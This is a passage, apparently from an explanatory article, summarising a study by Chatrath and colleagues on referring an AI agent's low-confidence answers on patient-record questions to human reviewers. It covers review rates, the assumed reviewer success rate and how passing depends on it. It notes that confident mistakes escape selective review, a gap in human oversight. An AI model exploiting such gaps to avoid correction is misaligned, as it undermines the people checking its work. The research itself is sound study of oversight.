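Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. No person reviewed the referred cases, so the researchers assumed that *h* was 90%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target accuracy of 76%, people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better.

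These results depend on how often reviewers are assumed to succeed. With Sonnet 5, reliability on the new cases was 85.6% assuming reviewers succeeded 90% of the time. It would fall to about 80% if they succeeded 70% of the time, and to about 74%, below the target, if they succeeded half the time.

The method also gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which an arrangement still passes, allowing for statistical uncertainty. This minimum ranged from 66% to 89% across the 15 systems that passed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the 89% minimum, reviewers could do only slightly worse than assumed before the arrangement failed. An organisation could compare the minimum for its system with its own reviewers' record, which is much more useful than a general promise that a person will check.

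Even a measured *h* would leave out the mistakes the agent was confident about, as any selective review does, so it would not be a detection rate. Chatrath and colleagues also point out that referred cases may be harder than average, so a success rate from ordinary cases could be too high for them.

The calculation is simple because people step in only after the agent has finished, so researchers can try different thresholds on the same saved runs. If a person can correct the agent or take over partway through, everything that follows may change, so the saved runs no longer apply and researchers have to run or simulate each arrangement separately. Chatrath and colleagues explain how their method would cover this, but their case study doesn't include it, so they report no success rate for people who supervise an agent while it works.
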